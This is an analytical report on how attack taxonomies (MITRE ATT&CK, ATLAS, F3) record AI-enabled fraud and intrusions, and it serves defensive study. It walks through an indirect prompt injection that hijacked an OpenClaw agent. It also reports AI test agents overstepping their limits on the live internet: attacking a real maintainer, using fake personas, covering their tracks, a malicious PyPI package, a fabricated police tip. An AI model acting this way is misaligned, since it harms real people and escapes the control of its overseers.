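The catalogues mention much of what AI changed in these frauds, but only in general descriptions. The entry for Written Content, in the copy published by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, gives AI translation into a target's native language as an example. The entry for Audio-Visual Content notes that AI has let attackers produce synthetic media at scale. The ATLAS entry for Generate Deepfakes (AML.T0088) describes generative AI as reducing the skill and effort needed, according to insidejob's *Generate Deepfakes*, an unofficial copy.

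None of this appears in the mapping of a particular case. Suppose one scammer writes his own messages to eight people in Spanish, his native language, while another has a model chat with 8,000 people in ten languages she doesn't speak. Both get the ID for Written Content, because MITRE's definition of the technique includes text that people write themselves. An investigator who had counted the victims and languages could include the counts in a free-text description, but the second scammer's own skill would be as hard to judge as the Mexican operator's.

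F3 covers these changes even less, though its rules would allow MITRE to add some of them. As in ATT&CK, a new behavior is more likely to get its own entry if defenders would treat it differently. Cloned voices could qualify, and a separate sub-technique for them would be useful, because a bank that identifies callers by their voices has to change its procedure once anyone can copy a customer's voice. Defenders probably wouldn't treat a scam email differently just because its English was better.

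### Counting AI-related fraud

Official totals for fraud losses include cases with and without AI, so it is hard to tell how much of the money lost involves AI. The FBI reported more than $50 billion in losses from 2020 to 2024, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and Berninger puts the latest annual figure for Americans at $17.6 billion.

The growth in total losses can't settle the question either. Nasdaq, the US stock exchange company, estimated worldwide fraud losses at $485.6 billion in 2023 and $579 billion in 2025, an increase of about 19%. Generative AI spread quickly in those years, but Berninger also blames cryptocurrency markets and the growth of digital payments.

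The FBI's figures come from complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, and victims can report that a fraud involved AI only if they noticed it at the time or found out later. Someone at Arup must eventually have discovered that the executive on the call was fake, but a dating app user who never learned that AI was involved might report an ordinary romance scam or nothing. Counts based on complaints therefore probably miss many frauds in which AI only wrote the messages. Victims can also make the opposite mistake and report a deepfake when the caller was a human mimic.

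Companies that sell fraud protection publish figures too, but their categories can be vague. Adaptive Security cites a report by Sumsub, an identity verification company, in which "sophisticated fraud" rose 180% in a year. The category combines AI-generated identities with advanced deception and social engineering, so the figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI.

As with break-ins, a model provider sees only part of a fraud. Anthropic could count the personas on the dating apps because Claude was playing them, but the payments went through app stores and other processors. Estimating losses reliably would require both sets of records.

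## Hijacked AI agents and agents that intrude without a hostile operator

In the attacks described so far, a spy, criminal or fraudster used AI as a tool. An AI system can also be the victim, as when an outsider tricks a company's assistant into sending out company files. An agent can even break into a system that nobody told it to attack.

ATT&CK best suits cases where an attacker uses AI, because it treats a model as one more tool. MITRE built ATLAS mainly to describe attacks on AI systems. F3 describes fraudsters' behavior and does not specifically address AI in any role. None of the three was built to describe an agent that attacks without a hostile person directing it.

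### What ATLAS covers

ATLAS began in 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which MITRE developed with Microsoft and others, according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. It typically covered attacks on the models themselves, such as corrupting the data a model learns from or crafting an input that it will misclassify. Most of its tactics come from ATT&CK. The two it adds are AI Model Access, which covers how an attacker gets to use a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparing an attack on a model.

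Published counts of ATLAS's tactics differ. *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an unofficial guide, gives 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies for version 5.4.0, released in February 2026. CyberDefenders also gives 16 tactics for the May release, but Cyber Compliance Watch gives 14. MITRE's notes for the 2021 launch list 16 tactics, 14 of them imported from ATT&CK, so the count of 14 may come from an older matrix or leave out the two tactics unique to ATLAS.

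Judging by the same notes, the claim that ATLAS has no tactic for lateral movement is probably wrong, or based on a version of the matrix that didn't display the tactic. ATT&CK had exactly 14 tactics in 2021, so if MITRE imported 14, Lateral Movement was among them. ATLAS data now list it as AML.TA0015.

ATLAS's list of techniques has grown much faster than its list of tactics. It launched with only 30 techniques and 13 case studies. Few of the additions concern attackers who use AI against ordinary targets. The main ones are the entry for malicious commands that covers LAMEHUG and the entries for deepfakes. ATLAS has no technique like "model chooses which stolen password to try", because no AI system is under attack in that step.

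### New techniques for agents

Since October 2025, MITRE has added many techniques for attacks on AI agents. An agent is a more useful target than a chatbot because it can run programs, read files and send messages with its owner's permissions.

One example is OpenClaw (formerly ClawdBot), a personal assistant that people run on their own devices and talk to through ordinary messaging apps. In February 2026, MITRE (2026) investigated four ways of attacking it and mapped them to ATLAS. The table shows some of the techniques, with MITRE's maturity ratings. "Realized" means attackers have used the technique in a real incident, and "demonstrated" means researchers have shown it working on a realistic system.

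| ATLAS technique | What the attacker does | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Context Poisoning | Plants false information or instructions in the agent's memory or current conversation | Demonstrated |
| Modify AI Agent Configuration | Changes the agent's settings, for example to turn off a security feature | Demonstrated |
| Credentials from AI Agent Configuration | Reads passwords and keys stored in the agent's settings | Demonstrated |
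| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Has the agent send data out with its own tools, such as email | Realized |
| Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Has the agent delete data | Demonstrated |

MITRE describes seven of the techniques it found as new and "unique to OpenClaw", which seems too strong because MITRE says in the same report that all the techniques had been demonstrated or realized elsewhere. Other agents also store credentials in their settings and keep a memory that an attacker could poison.

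MITRE dates all four cases in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) to a ten-day period, and all were demonstrations by security researchers. They show what is possible and which techniques researchers found convenient. They are weak evidence for Sundar's claim that the work identified "chokepoint" techniques that adversaries rely on. CyberDefenders overlooks the difference between demonstrations and attacks when it describes ATLAS case studies as real attacks on real systems.

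### A hijacked assistant in two catalogues

In the most elaborate of the four cases, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a webpage to take lasting control of an OpenClaw agent. The page contained an indirect prompt injection, which is an instruction hidden in material that a model reads while doing another task. The agent followed the instruction and ran a script that added further instructions to the agent's future prompts. The researchers could then send the agent commands from their own server.

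The ATLAS case study has 18 steps and 17 techniques, according to a copy in PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*. The table below is a shorter, illustrative mapping to both catalogues and omits the AI-related techniques that MITRE added to ATT&CK in version 20.

| Step | ATLAS | ATT&CK |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers prepare the webpage | Resource Development tactic | T1608 Stage Capabilities |
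| The agent reads the page and obeys it | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | No close match |
| The agent runs a script on its owner's computer | AI Agent Tool Invocation | T1059 Command and Scripting Interpreter |
| The script changes the agent's future prompts | AI Agent Context Poisoning | Persistence tactic |
| The agent takes orders from an outside server | Command and Control tactic | T1071 Application Layer Protocol |

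At the third step, ATLAS describes how the attacker got the agent to run the script, and ATT&CK describes what ran on the computer. A security team needs both columns. If it used only the ATT&CK column, it might remove the script and leave the planted instructions in place. It would know from the ATLAS column alone that someone had hijacked the agent, but would have little to search for on the computer.

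Neither column shows that the agent was using its owner's permissions. The computer treated the script as a normal action by the owner's assistant. A rule that flags unfamiliar programs could miss it, since the assistant runs scripts all day.

Analysts who use only ATT&CK have to stretch it to cover the second step. Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) maps the delivery of a prompt injection against OpenClaw to Phishing (T1566). Both involve a deceptive message, but they call for different defenses. Staff training helps against phishing but does not protect an agent. MITRE's countermeasures for prompt injection include restricting which tools an agent can use once it has read untrusted material.

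Real attackers have also targeted OpenClaw users, often by simpler means. Conscia, a Danish-based IT company, describes a campaign called ClawHavoc that put 341 malicious "skills", or add-ons, in OpenClaw's public registry. Most delivered a program that steals data from Macs. Trellix, a security company, found attackers using skills to persuade people to copy a command into their computers, supposedly to fix a fault. Here the attacker deceives the owner and doesn't need to hijack the agent. ATT&CK's User Execution (T1204) covers this well, and mapping it to prompt injection because OpenClaw was involved would be wrong.

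### The UK test

The third role is much harder to record. On July 28, 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, noticed data leaving one of its test systems through the anonymity network Tor. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had been trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tested seven models on two simulated networks, in 122 runs. Each agent had to solve a hacking challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting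 incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in a single run.

Nobody asked the agent to attack the project. According to AISI, it was looking for any route to a solution. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge couldn't be solved within its limits. That mistake can't be the whole cause, because agents also went beyond the challenge in runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI also hadn't told the agents to stay off the open internet or to leave real people alone.

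The attempt failed. A 24-year-old student, Sinan Can Demir, warned the project's maintainer that the code contained malware, and the agent tried to discredit him from a second fake account, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. AISI found no real-world harm, but says harm was narrowly avoided in several cases because of human vigilance.

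An analyst could map nearly everything the agents did. The table is illustrative and follows AISI's description.

| Action | Closest entry |
|---|---|
| Researches the project's maintainers | T1589 Gather Victim Identity Information |
| Creates fake people with their own accounts | T1585 Establish Accounts |
| Connects through Tor | T1090.003 Multi-hop Proxy |
| Submits malicious code to the project | T1195.001 Compromise Software Dependencies and Development Tools |
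| Uses the fake people to press for approval | T1684 Social Engineering |
| Sends people messages and harmful files | T1566 Phishing |
| Hides instructions for other people's AI coding tools | ATLAS: LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| Edits its earlier posts to look harmless | T1070 Indicator Removal |
| Leaves accounts and instructions for other agents to reuse | No close match |

The last action is the most unusual. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left. Criminals also share accounts, but normally with people they know or for an agreed price.

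Supply-chain attacks with several invented personas used to take a lot of planning, so a reader who saw only the IDs would probably picture a patient criminal or a spy agency. The IDs are accurate, but no such attacker was involved.

### Whether the model knew

The event would be easier to classify if investigators could establish whether Mythos 5 knew its targets were real. In its reasoning, the model called the people it was attacking "personas" and treated them as part of the exercise.

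Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tested how much that belief mattered. They took the run at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code and edited the summary of earlier work that the model relied on, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. The model then continued with simulated tools that couldn't reach the internet. Even with 16 edits, it went on with the attack in every sample. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

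The model also found poor reasons to think the maintainer was simulated. The project contained a file of instructions for Claude, and Mythos 5 often inferred from it that the maintainer must be an AI agent. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that a human programmer who uses AI tools would have the same file.

These results are good evidence that the model's stated belief didn't control what it did. They are weaker evidence about what it would do outside a test, because the follow-up experiments really were simulations and the model may have detected signs of that. The researchers still recommend treating such behavior as evidence of a real problem, since the original incident involved real people.

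Anthropic has revised its account of similar events. In July it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, and it later found a fourth. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Virtualization Review (2026) quotes the company's statement that it "saw no evidence" of a model "pursuing a goal of its own". At the time, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. In a later assessment, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased toward treating the internet as simulated despite considerable evidence against it, and that the company shouldn't have made such strong claims about what Claude believed. It still found no goals beyond the assigned task.

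In the most serious of the four incidents, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security vendor's database. For that vendor, this was an ordinary intrusion with a stolen login, and its staff would have had to respond before learning what had caused it.

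### Smaller unintended actions

Anthropic has also reported milder behavior in evaluations and internal use of Claude, including some cases that involved US government websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four categories and says they had minimal real-world impact.

| What Claude did | Closest ATT&CK entry | How well it fits |
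|---|---|---|
| Used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server | T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application | Well |
| Submitted a sensitive form on a real website | No close match | The website worked as intended |
| Got around a token or fee to reach data | T1550.001 Application Access Token, where it reused a token | Partly, since avoiding a fee isn't necessarily a break-in |
| Used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching webpages | No close match | The limits applied to Claude itself, so there was no victim |

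*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that one of the forms was a tip to the police that Claude had invented. A false tip could waste investigators' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, yet it involves no intrusion. ATT&CK and ATLAS describe these cases less well than they describe the AISI incident, because Claude was mostly misusing access that it already had or that anyone has.

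### The missing adversary

ATT&CK and ATLAS both assume that an adversary is behind the actions they list. CyberDefenders calls ATLAS "adversary-centric", and MITRE's entry for GTG-1002 attributes even Claude's actions to "the adversary". In the AISI incident, it is unclear who the adversary would be. There is no established practice for recording such an event, so the rest of this section is analysis.

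The assumption causes little trouble for tactics and techniques. Mythos 5 pursued several goals that ATT&CK includes, such as getting malicious code accepted. The assumption does cause trouble for the pages that collect techniques under a name. A group page for AISI would make no sense, because the institute wanted the challenge solved and never chose the maintainer as a target. A group page for Mythos 5 would suggest one actor with lasting aims, but the same model does unrelated work for many users. A software page comes closer, since Mythos 5 was working unattended. But it took unsanctioned actions in only about a fifth of its runs, so the page would list what the model might do, as an entry for ARTEX would.

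A campaign entry seems the least bad choice, provided it doesn't identify anyone as the adversary. ATLAS case studies could also describe such an event, although their labels don't fit it well. For example, PromptRiskDB's copies of these studies label the OpenClaw demonstrations "Exercise", but the AISI test was an exercise for the institute and a real attack for the maintainer.

These events arguably belong in attack catalogues. In a similar case, an OpenAI test agent got into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, called it "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and he is right about the cause. But Hugging Face still had an intruder, and the controls that would have stopped a criminal would have stopped the agent. However, if catalogues include such events, anyone who counts campaigns to measure how often criminals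 attack will also be counting laboratory accidents.

The technique IDs should stay, with a separate note on who set the task and what they had authorized. The note would matter if, for example, an online shop discovered that a delivery company's AI agent had used an old access token to download thousands of customer addresses. The shop's logs would be consistent with three explanations.

| Cause | Evidence at the delivery company | What would prevent a repeat |
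|---|---|---|
| An employee ordered the theft | The employee's instructions to the agent | Action against the employee |
| An outsider hijacked the agent | Hidden instructions in something the agent had read | Limits on what the agent can do after reading untrusted material |
| The agent was looking for one missing address and took them all | An ordinary request and no hidden instructions | Narrower access and clearer limits on the task |

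All three cases are classified as T1550.001 in ATT&CK. ATLAS adds prompt injection in the second case, but neither taxonomy distinguishes the first from the third. The shop can cancel the token without knowing the cause, but the delivery company needs to know the cause to fix the problem. The note would have to allow "unknown" as the cause until someone has examined the agent's records.

The note should rely more on instructions, permissions and logs than on the model's own explanation, because Mythos 5's explanations were unreliable. It should also record which safeguards were off, because AISI's test conditions differ from those of public products. The note can leave intent open. Anthropic's ARiES score already includes points for dangerous results when the user meant no harm, and lawyers can often start from the act as well. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, suggests that when an agent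 violates a platform's terms, that breach may be the most immediate legal issue. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that the agents had violated its terms.

Recording whether the operator authorized an intrusion would be useful even when the operator is a criminal. If an extortionist tells an agent to steal from a law firm and the agent also breaks into the firm's hospital client, the extortionist is responsible for starting the attack but did not choose the hospital. An investigator who assumed he chose it might spend weeks looking for his motive.

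## Changes made and proposed to the taxonomies

MITRE has added AI-related techniques to ATT&CK in three main steps, one in 2024 and two in 2026. In June 2026, before the third step, Anthropic argued that ATT&CK still had no ID for a model that runs an attack by itself. The third step, in October, mainly added ways of attacking AI systems, so that ID is still missing. A new technique for orchestration would fit ATT&CK's rules badly, even though it is the obvious remedy, and there are simpler ways to record some of what is missing.

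### The "LLM-themed" techniques of 2024

On February 14, 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described how five state-linked groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia had used OpenAI's large language models (LLMs). Microsoft's post, *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI*, proposed nine "LLM-themed" techniques as a shared vocabulary for such misuse. Each was something attackers already did, now done with an LLM's help, such as "LLM-informed reconnaissance", "LLM-supported social engineering" and "LLM-assisted vulnerability research".

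These labels would have made AI use visible in every mapping, but many behaviors would have had two entries, one with AI and one without. Before choosing an ID for a phishing email, an analyst would have had to work out whether a model wrote it, which is seldom possible from the email alone.

MITRE added a single ID instead, Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence (T1588.007). It covers attackers who get access to generative AI tools for help with research, scripts, malware, phishing or fraud. *T1588.007*, from the security company Glexia, reproduces MITRE's entry. Its references include both posts from February 2024 and a 2019 newspaper report about fraudsters who used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice. The press was therefore reporting AI-assisted crime about five years before MITRE gave it an ID.

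One ID that covers so many uses can't be very informative. MITRE links it to both GTG-1002 and LazyWiper, a script that overwrites files, which attackers used against a Polish manufacturer in December 2025. According to MITRE's description, a language model is believed to have written LazyWiper. If so, the model probably finished its work before the attack began, whereas Claude did much of GTG-1002's work inside the victims' networks.

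### New techniques in version 19

Version 19, released on April 28, 2026, added more specific entries for two uses of AI. The first is Query Public AI Services (T1682), which covers attackers who use a chatbot or similar service to research their targets. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) reports that APT42, an Iranian group, used language models to find official email addresses and research potential business partners, and that Kimsuky, a North Korean group, used them to identify think tanks, government organizations and experts to target. Microsoft had described Kimsuky doing this in February 2024 under "LLM-informed reconnaissance", one of its nine labels, and T1682 is a close equivalent of that label in ATT&CK.

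The second is Generate Content (T1683), which covers text, audio and video that attackers use to deceive people. It excludes malicious code and scripts, which MITRE ATT&CK puts under Develop Capabilities (T1587).

Suppose a thief subscribes to a chatbot, asks it who handles payroll at a port authority, has it write an email that appears to come from the port's bank, and sends the email. An analyst who knew all this could record T1588.007 for the subscription, T1682 for the question, T1683.001 (Written Content) for the email, and T1566 (Phishing) for sending it. If the chatbot had also suggested the port authority as a victim, the analyst would record the same four IDs.

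T1682 is surprising because it comes close to treating a tool as a technique. The thief could have found the payroll staff with a search engine, which ATT&CK covers under Search Open Websites/Domains (T1593). Either search would have served the same goal and left little trace at the port authority. MITRE distinguishes the two by noting that AI services can "synthesize, aggregate, and analyze publicly available information at scale". This is a useful precedent for anyone who wants ATT&CK to record more about AI, because it suggests that a large enough change in scale can help justify a new entry.

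The boundary of T1682 is a little arbitrary. It covers publicly accessible services, so a group that asked the same questions of an open model running on its own computer would fit less well.

Another version 19 addition covers invisible characters that hide malicious content in files or text, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*. Attackers can use these characters to give a model instructions that people can't see, though the method isn't specific to AI.

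### The split of Defense Evasion

MITRE's biggest change in version 19 was to split the Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth, for hiding from defenses, and Defense Impairment, for disabling or weakening them. This change was not about AI. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, a study site's copy of the version 20 matrix, has 31 techniques under Stealth and 18 under Defense Impairment, with none under both. Anthropic could therefore assign many of its old Defense Evasion observations to one of the new tactics with little further judgment.

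Finding the right new technique is harder when the old one has been split. More than half of Anthropic's banned accounts used Claude for Impair Defenses (T1562), which no longer exists under that ID. Hermes Codex describes it as merged into Disable or Modify Tools (T1685), but some of its former sub-techniques, such as Safe Mode Boot (T1688) and Downgrade Attack (T1689), are now separate techniques. Someone who had recorded only T1562 would have to return to the original evidence to choose the right one.

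A practical argument against reorganizing ATT&CK around AI is that every change to its structure makes work for people who have built detection rules, training material and existing mappings on it. Version 19 made such a change, but it at least introduced a distinction that matters for defense, because a program that hides from antivirus software requires a different response from one that turns it off.

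### What version 20 added

Version 20, released on October 13, 2026, includes "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques", according to its notes. The Enterprise catalogue grew by five techniques and four sub-techniques, which matches Rees's count of nine additions. The table lists the additions that concern AI or might involve it.

| Addition | Tactic | Whose AI it involves |
|---|---|---|
| T1698 Indirect Prompt Injection | Execution | The victim's |
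| T1699 Direct Prompt Injection | Execution | Normally the victim's |
| Data theft through AI agents | Exfiltration, to judge by its purpose | Probably the victim's |
| T1696 Anti-Automation Evasion, with two sub-techniques | Stealth | The attacker's, if any |

The third row comes from 三村 (2026), in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, a Japanese trade report. ATLAS already has a similar technique, in which the attacker gets a victim's agent to send data out using the agent's own tools. Judging by its name, the fourth row seems to cover ways around controls that block automated programs. An attacker's agent might need to get past such controls, but so might an ordinary script.

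The remaining additions are one technique and two sub-techniques. The technique is stealing app-specific passwords, which can get attackers past multifactor authentication. One sub-technique falls under Stage Capabilities (T1608), and the other under Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). The first of these categories covers putting malicious material in place for later use and the second covers interfering with security tools, so running a whole attack would not fit as a sub-technique of either.

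So none of the nine additions appears to cover orchestration or autonomous decisions. MITRE may also have revised older entries to mention agents, but a revised entry's ID would still apply to human attackers too, so it wouldn't show whether a model chose the steps of an attack.

Version 20 of ATT&CK does fill the gap for attacks on AI systems. In the OpenClaw demonstration, the agent read a webpage and obeyed instructions hidden there. ATT&CK previously had no close match for this step, so analysts had to use Phishing. Indirect Prompt Injection now covers it. The technique also covers the instructions that agents in the UK test hid for other people's AI coding tools.

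MITRE's ATLAS catalogue already had prompt injection as a single technique that could be direct, indirect or triggered by a later event. ATT&CK has two techniques for it. A team that uses both catalogues will have to translate between them, and a program that counts only top-level techniques could count two in ATT&CK where it counts one in ATLAS.

Direct Prompt Injection might apply to some attackers who use AI. The ATLAS definition includes people who get a model to produce harmful content for them, and according to MITRE, the operators in the GTG-1002 campaign manipulated Claude Code. If ATT&CK's definition is equally broad, an analyst could add T1699 to that campaign. The ID would show that the attackers had manipulated a model, but not which decisions the model made afterward.

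### Three positions on revision

The Russian security company Positive Technologies summarizes MITRE's position in *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026). It says MITRE focuses on behavior instead of particular tools, and that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper while the underlying actions stay the same. MITRE similarly writes in T1588.007 that an attacker who uses a public model is "essentially outsourcing or automating certain tasks to the tool".

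The best argument for this position is that it keeps the catalogue useful for defense. A measure that stops attackers from copying passwords out of memory works whether a person or a model typed the command. The position also keeps entries stable, because models change every few weeks and an entry that described what a particular model could do would soon be wrong.

In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Research released around the Black Hat security conference in August had also suggested that AI was speeding up familiar kinds of attacks, according to THE Journal's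 *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026).

This is the most useful of the three positions for a company with unpatched servers, because it directs attention to work the company already knows how to do. But it doesn't settle what a catalogue should record. ATT&CK leaves out speed, cost and persistence (the agency uses "persistence" to mean that attackers keep trying, while ATT&CK's Persistence tactic means keeping access to a system). Someone could agree that the attacks are familiar and still want to know whether each one took three hours or three weeks.

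Anthropic wants ATT&CK to change. Guru and colleagues propose "new cross-cutting categories" for agentic, autonomous and decision-making behaviors that link several techniques, such as a model selecting targets by itself. Their best evidence is GTG-1002, which broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Ranking attackers by number of techniques would have put it well above the median account, but roughly level with dozens of medium-risk accounts and below several low-risk ones.

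That shows a weakness in the profiles, but the proposal is vague. A cross-cutting category could be a tactic, a technique that appears under many tactics, or a tag that analysts add to other techniques, and these would work very differently. Anthropic also has more use for such a category than most organizations, because it can read what an attacker asked Claude to do, while a victim usually has only the results.

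The disagreement is largely about what ATT&CK is for, and many teams use it both to choose what to block and to study attacks. MITRE and the National Cyber Security Centre are right that a defender choosing what to block seldom needs to know who chose the step, but Anthropic is right that anyone comparing attackers or working out how attacks are changing does need to know.

### Would orchestration qualify as a technique?

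If someone proposed a technique called Agentic Orchestration, defined as having a model choose and launch the steps of an attack, it would meet MITRE's requirement for evidence of use. There is now plenty of evidence, including GTG-1002, GTG-2002, and the intrusions that used ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI. MITRE's other requirements would be harder to meet.

Orchestration has no particular goal, since an attacker can use it for anything from reconnaissance to data theft. MITRE could list it under several tactics, as it lists Valid Accounts (T1078) under four. But a stolen login serves a specific purpose under each of those four, such as gaining access or avoiding detection. Agentic Orchestration would probably have to appear under nearly every tactic, so readers would learn very little from the tactic about what the attacker had been doing.

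Victims usually can't observe whether a model chose the attacker's actions either. Logs record the scans, logins and file transfers, and investigators have to infer that a model chose them. The signs the FBI suggests, such as fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests, are reasonable grounds for suspicion, but an ordinary script can also be fast, and an operator can slow an agent to a human pace. Sometimes the evidence is stronger, such as when malware contacts a model from the victim's computer.

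However, MITRE has included other AI techniques that victims can't observe. MITRE's *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026), which covers T1682, says that much of the activity "takes place outside the visibility of the target organization" and suggests looking for related stages of the attack instead, such as initial access. The entry for Generate Content gives the same advice, and MITRE warns that preventive controls can't easily stop either technique.

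This precedent only partly supports adding an entry for orchestration. T1682 and T1683 describe preparation, which ATT&CK places on a separate platform called PRE because it happens before the attacker reaches the victim. An agent that orchestrates an intrusion also makes decisions inside the victim's network, where defenders expect an entry to help them find signs of an attack in their logs.

The case for giving orchestration an entry depends partly on whether defenders would act differently if they knew a model was in charge. They might cancel stolen credentials automatically, as the FBI recommends, but that counters speed and works equally well against a fast script. A company could target models specifically by leaving text in its network that would mislead any model that read it. A person would ignore the text, and a fixed script would never process it. If such decoys proved reliable,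 orchestration would have its own countermeasure and a much stronger claim to an entry.

Analysts would also have to agree on when to use the ID, which is difficult because autonomy is a matter of degree. GTG-1002's operators made only a few critical decisions in each hacking campaign. The Mexican operator seems to have supervised Claude more closely, but Dragos reports that Gambit's researchers still found substantial evidence that AI models did core parts of the work. LAMEHUG's model only wrote commands for tasks that the malware's developers had chosen. Most analysts would probably assign Agentic Orchestration to GTG-1002 and not to LAMEHUG, but they could easily disagree about the Mexican case. Annotators already disagree about techniques with much clearer definitions.

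The source of the evidence would also bias the results. Anthropic could assign the ID to attackers who used Claude, but few people could assign it to a group that ran an open model on its own servers. If MITRE's campaign entries showed orchestration mostly with commercial models, that might only be because the providers of those models had published what they saw.

Even a perfectly reliable ID would add only one entry to a mapping. GTG-1002's list would grow from 26 entries to 27, and a reader still couldn't tell which of the other 26 steps Claude chose. The ID would mainly help analysts search for agent-run campaigns and count them.

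A narrower addition, such as a sub-technique of Develop Capabilities for building an agent framework, could pass the tests more easily. Building a framework is a definite action with one purpose, preparing for an attack. Victims can't observe it, but they can't observe most of the other entries under the same tactic either. The sub-technique would give an ID to the scaffolding that GTG-1002's operators built, which MITRE's current entry for the campaign leaves out. Attackers who download ARTEX would still come under Obtain Capabilities: Tool (T1588.002). The sub-technique would show which attackers had built an agent framework, but not how much they let it decide.

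### Recording the sequence with Attack Flow

Attack Flow, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's format for describing incidents, shows how an attacker's actions connect. An analyst represents each action as a box, usually with a technique ID, and links the boxes with arrows. The format can also include times, conditions and the machines that an action affected. According to the Center's *Blog Posts*, version 4 is meant to help defenders connect evidence from an incident and add the context they need to act on it.

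For the CyberStrikeAI intrusion, a list of techniques includes the relay as Internal Proxy (T1090.001), but an Attack Flow diagram could also show that the framework set it up after direct connections had failed. A defender who saw that would know that blocking outside connections had worked for a while and that traffic between servers should be restricted next.

The arrow would not show who noticed the failure and thought of a relay. An analyst could add that to the box's description, but this would be free text, with the same disadvantages as MITRE's procedure descriptions.

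A diagram also takes more evidence and more work than a list. The analyst has to know the order of events, and published reports often omit it or describe several victims together. GTG-1002 attacked about 30 organizations. A single diagram would have to combine attacks that may have gone differently, and a separate diagram for each organization would need details that Anthropic hasn't published. Attack Flow works best for a single intrusion that investigators know well.

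### Adding fields for decisions and speed

MITRE could instead add fields to its campaign entries, as it has done for techniques in ATLAS. In 2025, it added a "Technique Maturity" field to the ATLAS data, the source of the "demonstrated" and "realized" ratings for the attacks on OpenClaw. The field lets people filter out laboratory results without reading every entry, and MITRE didn't have to create new techniques to add it.

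Maturity is easier to record than autonomy because it applies to a technique as a whole. Autonomy can change from one step to the next, so a campaign entry would need a field beside each procedure for who made the decisions. The field could be set to person, model, fixed program or unknown. "Unknown" would be essential because readers might take a blank to mean that a person had decided.

A single percentage for the whole campaign, like Anthropic's 80 to 90% for GTG-1002, would be simpler but much less useful, because another company might count differently.

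The table below annotates part of the GTG-1002 campaign in this way. The IDs come from MITRE's entry, and the decisions and times come from Anthropic's November 2025 report. The last column is an inference about what an ordinary company's logs would contain.

| Step | ID | Who decided | Time | What the victim could see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude scans the target and finds a flaw | T1595.002 | A person chose the target, and the model chose where to look | 1 to 4 hours, including the next step | The scan |
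| Claude writes an exploit and tests it | T1587.004 | Model | Included above | Possibly the test |
| An operator reads the findings and approves the attack | None | Person | 2 to 10 minutes | Nothing |
| Claude uses the exploit | T1190 | Person, by approving it | Unknown | The break-in |
| Claude tries stolen credentials on internal systems | T1078 | A person authorized their use, and the model worked out where they gave access | Unknown | The logins |

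Even four values would be too few for the first and last rows. In both, a person set the limits and the model chose within them, which is probably how people normally use agents. MITRE could allow two values for a step, one for whoever authorized it and one for whoever worked out the details.

The operator's approval is the most important human decision in the table, but it has no technique ID. A field attached to techniques could record it only in the next row, under the exploit. Attack Flow would represent it better, because the approval could have its own box between the two techniques.

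If the victim's staff had filled in the table alone, they would have written "unknown" in every row under "Who decided". They could still have recorded the times of the scan, the break-in and the logins, but the short pause for approval would have looked like any other gap in the log.

Speed would therefore be the better field to add first. More organizations could fill it in, and two analysts with the same logs should get nearly the same answer. MITRE's campaign entries give dates only to the month, so even two new fields would be a considerable improvement. One would record the hours from first access to administrator rights, and the other the hours from first access to the theft. A company could compare those hours with how long its own staff take to respond to an alert. MITRE could also add the figures to older entries where investigators have published them, which would show whether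 attacks by agents are faster than earlier ones.

Uplift is the hardest to turn into a field. Investigators can observe how long an attack took and can sometimes find out who made a decision, but they can only estimate how the same attacker would have done without AI. Jacob Klein's estimate that GTG-1002's work would otherwise have needed about ten people is worth including in a campaign's description, along with the reasoning behind it. If MITRE reduced it to "high uplift" in a field, programs could sort by it, but readers could easily mistake the estimate for a measurement.
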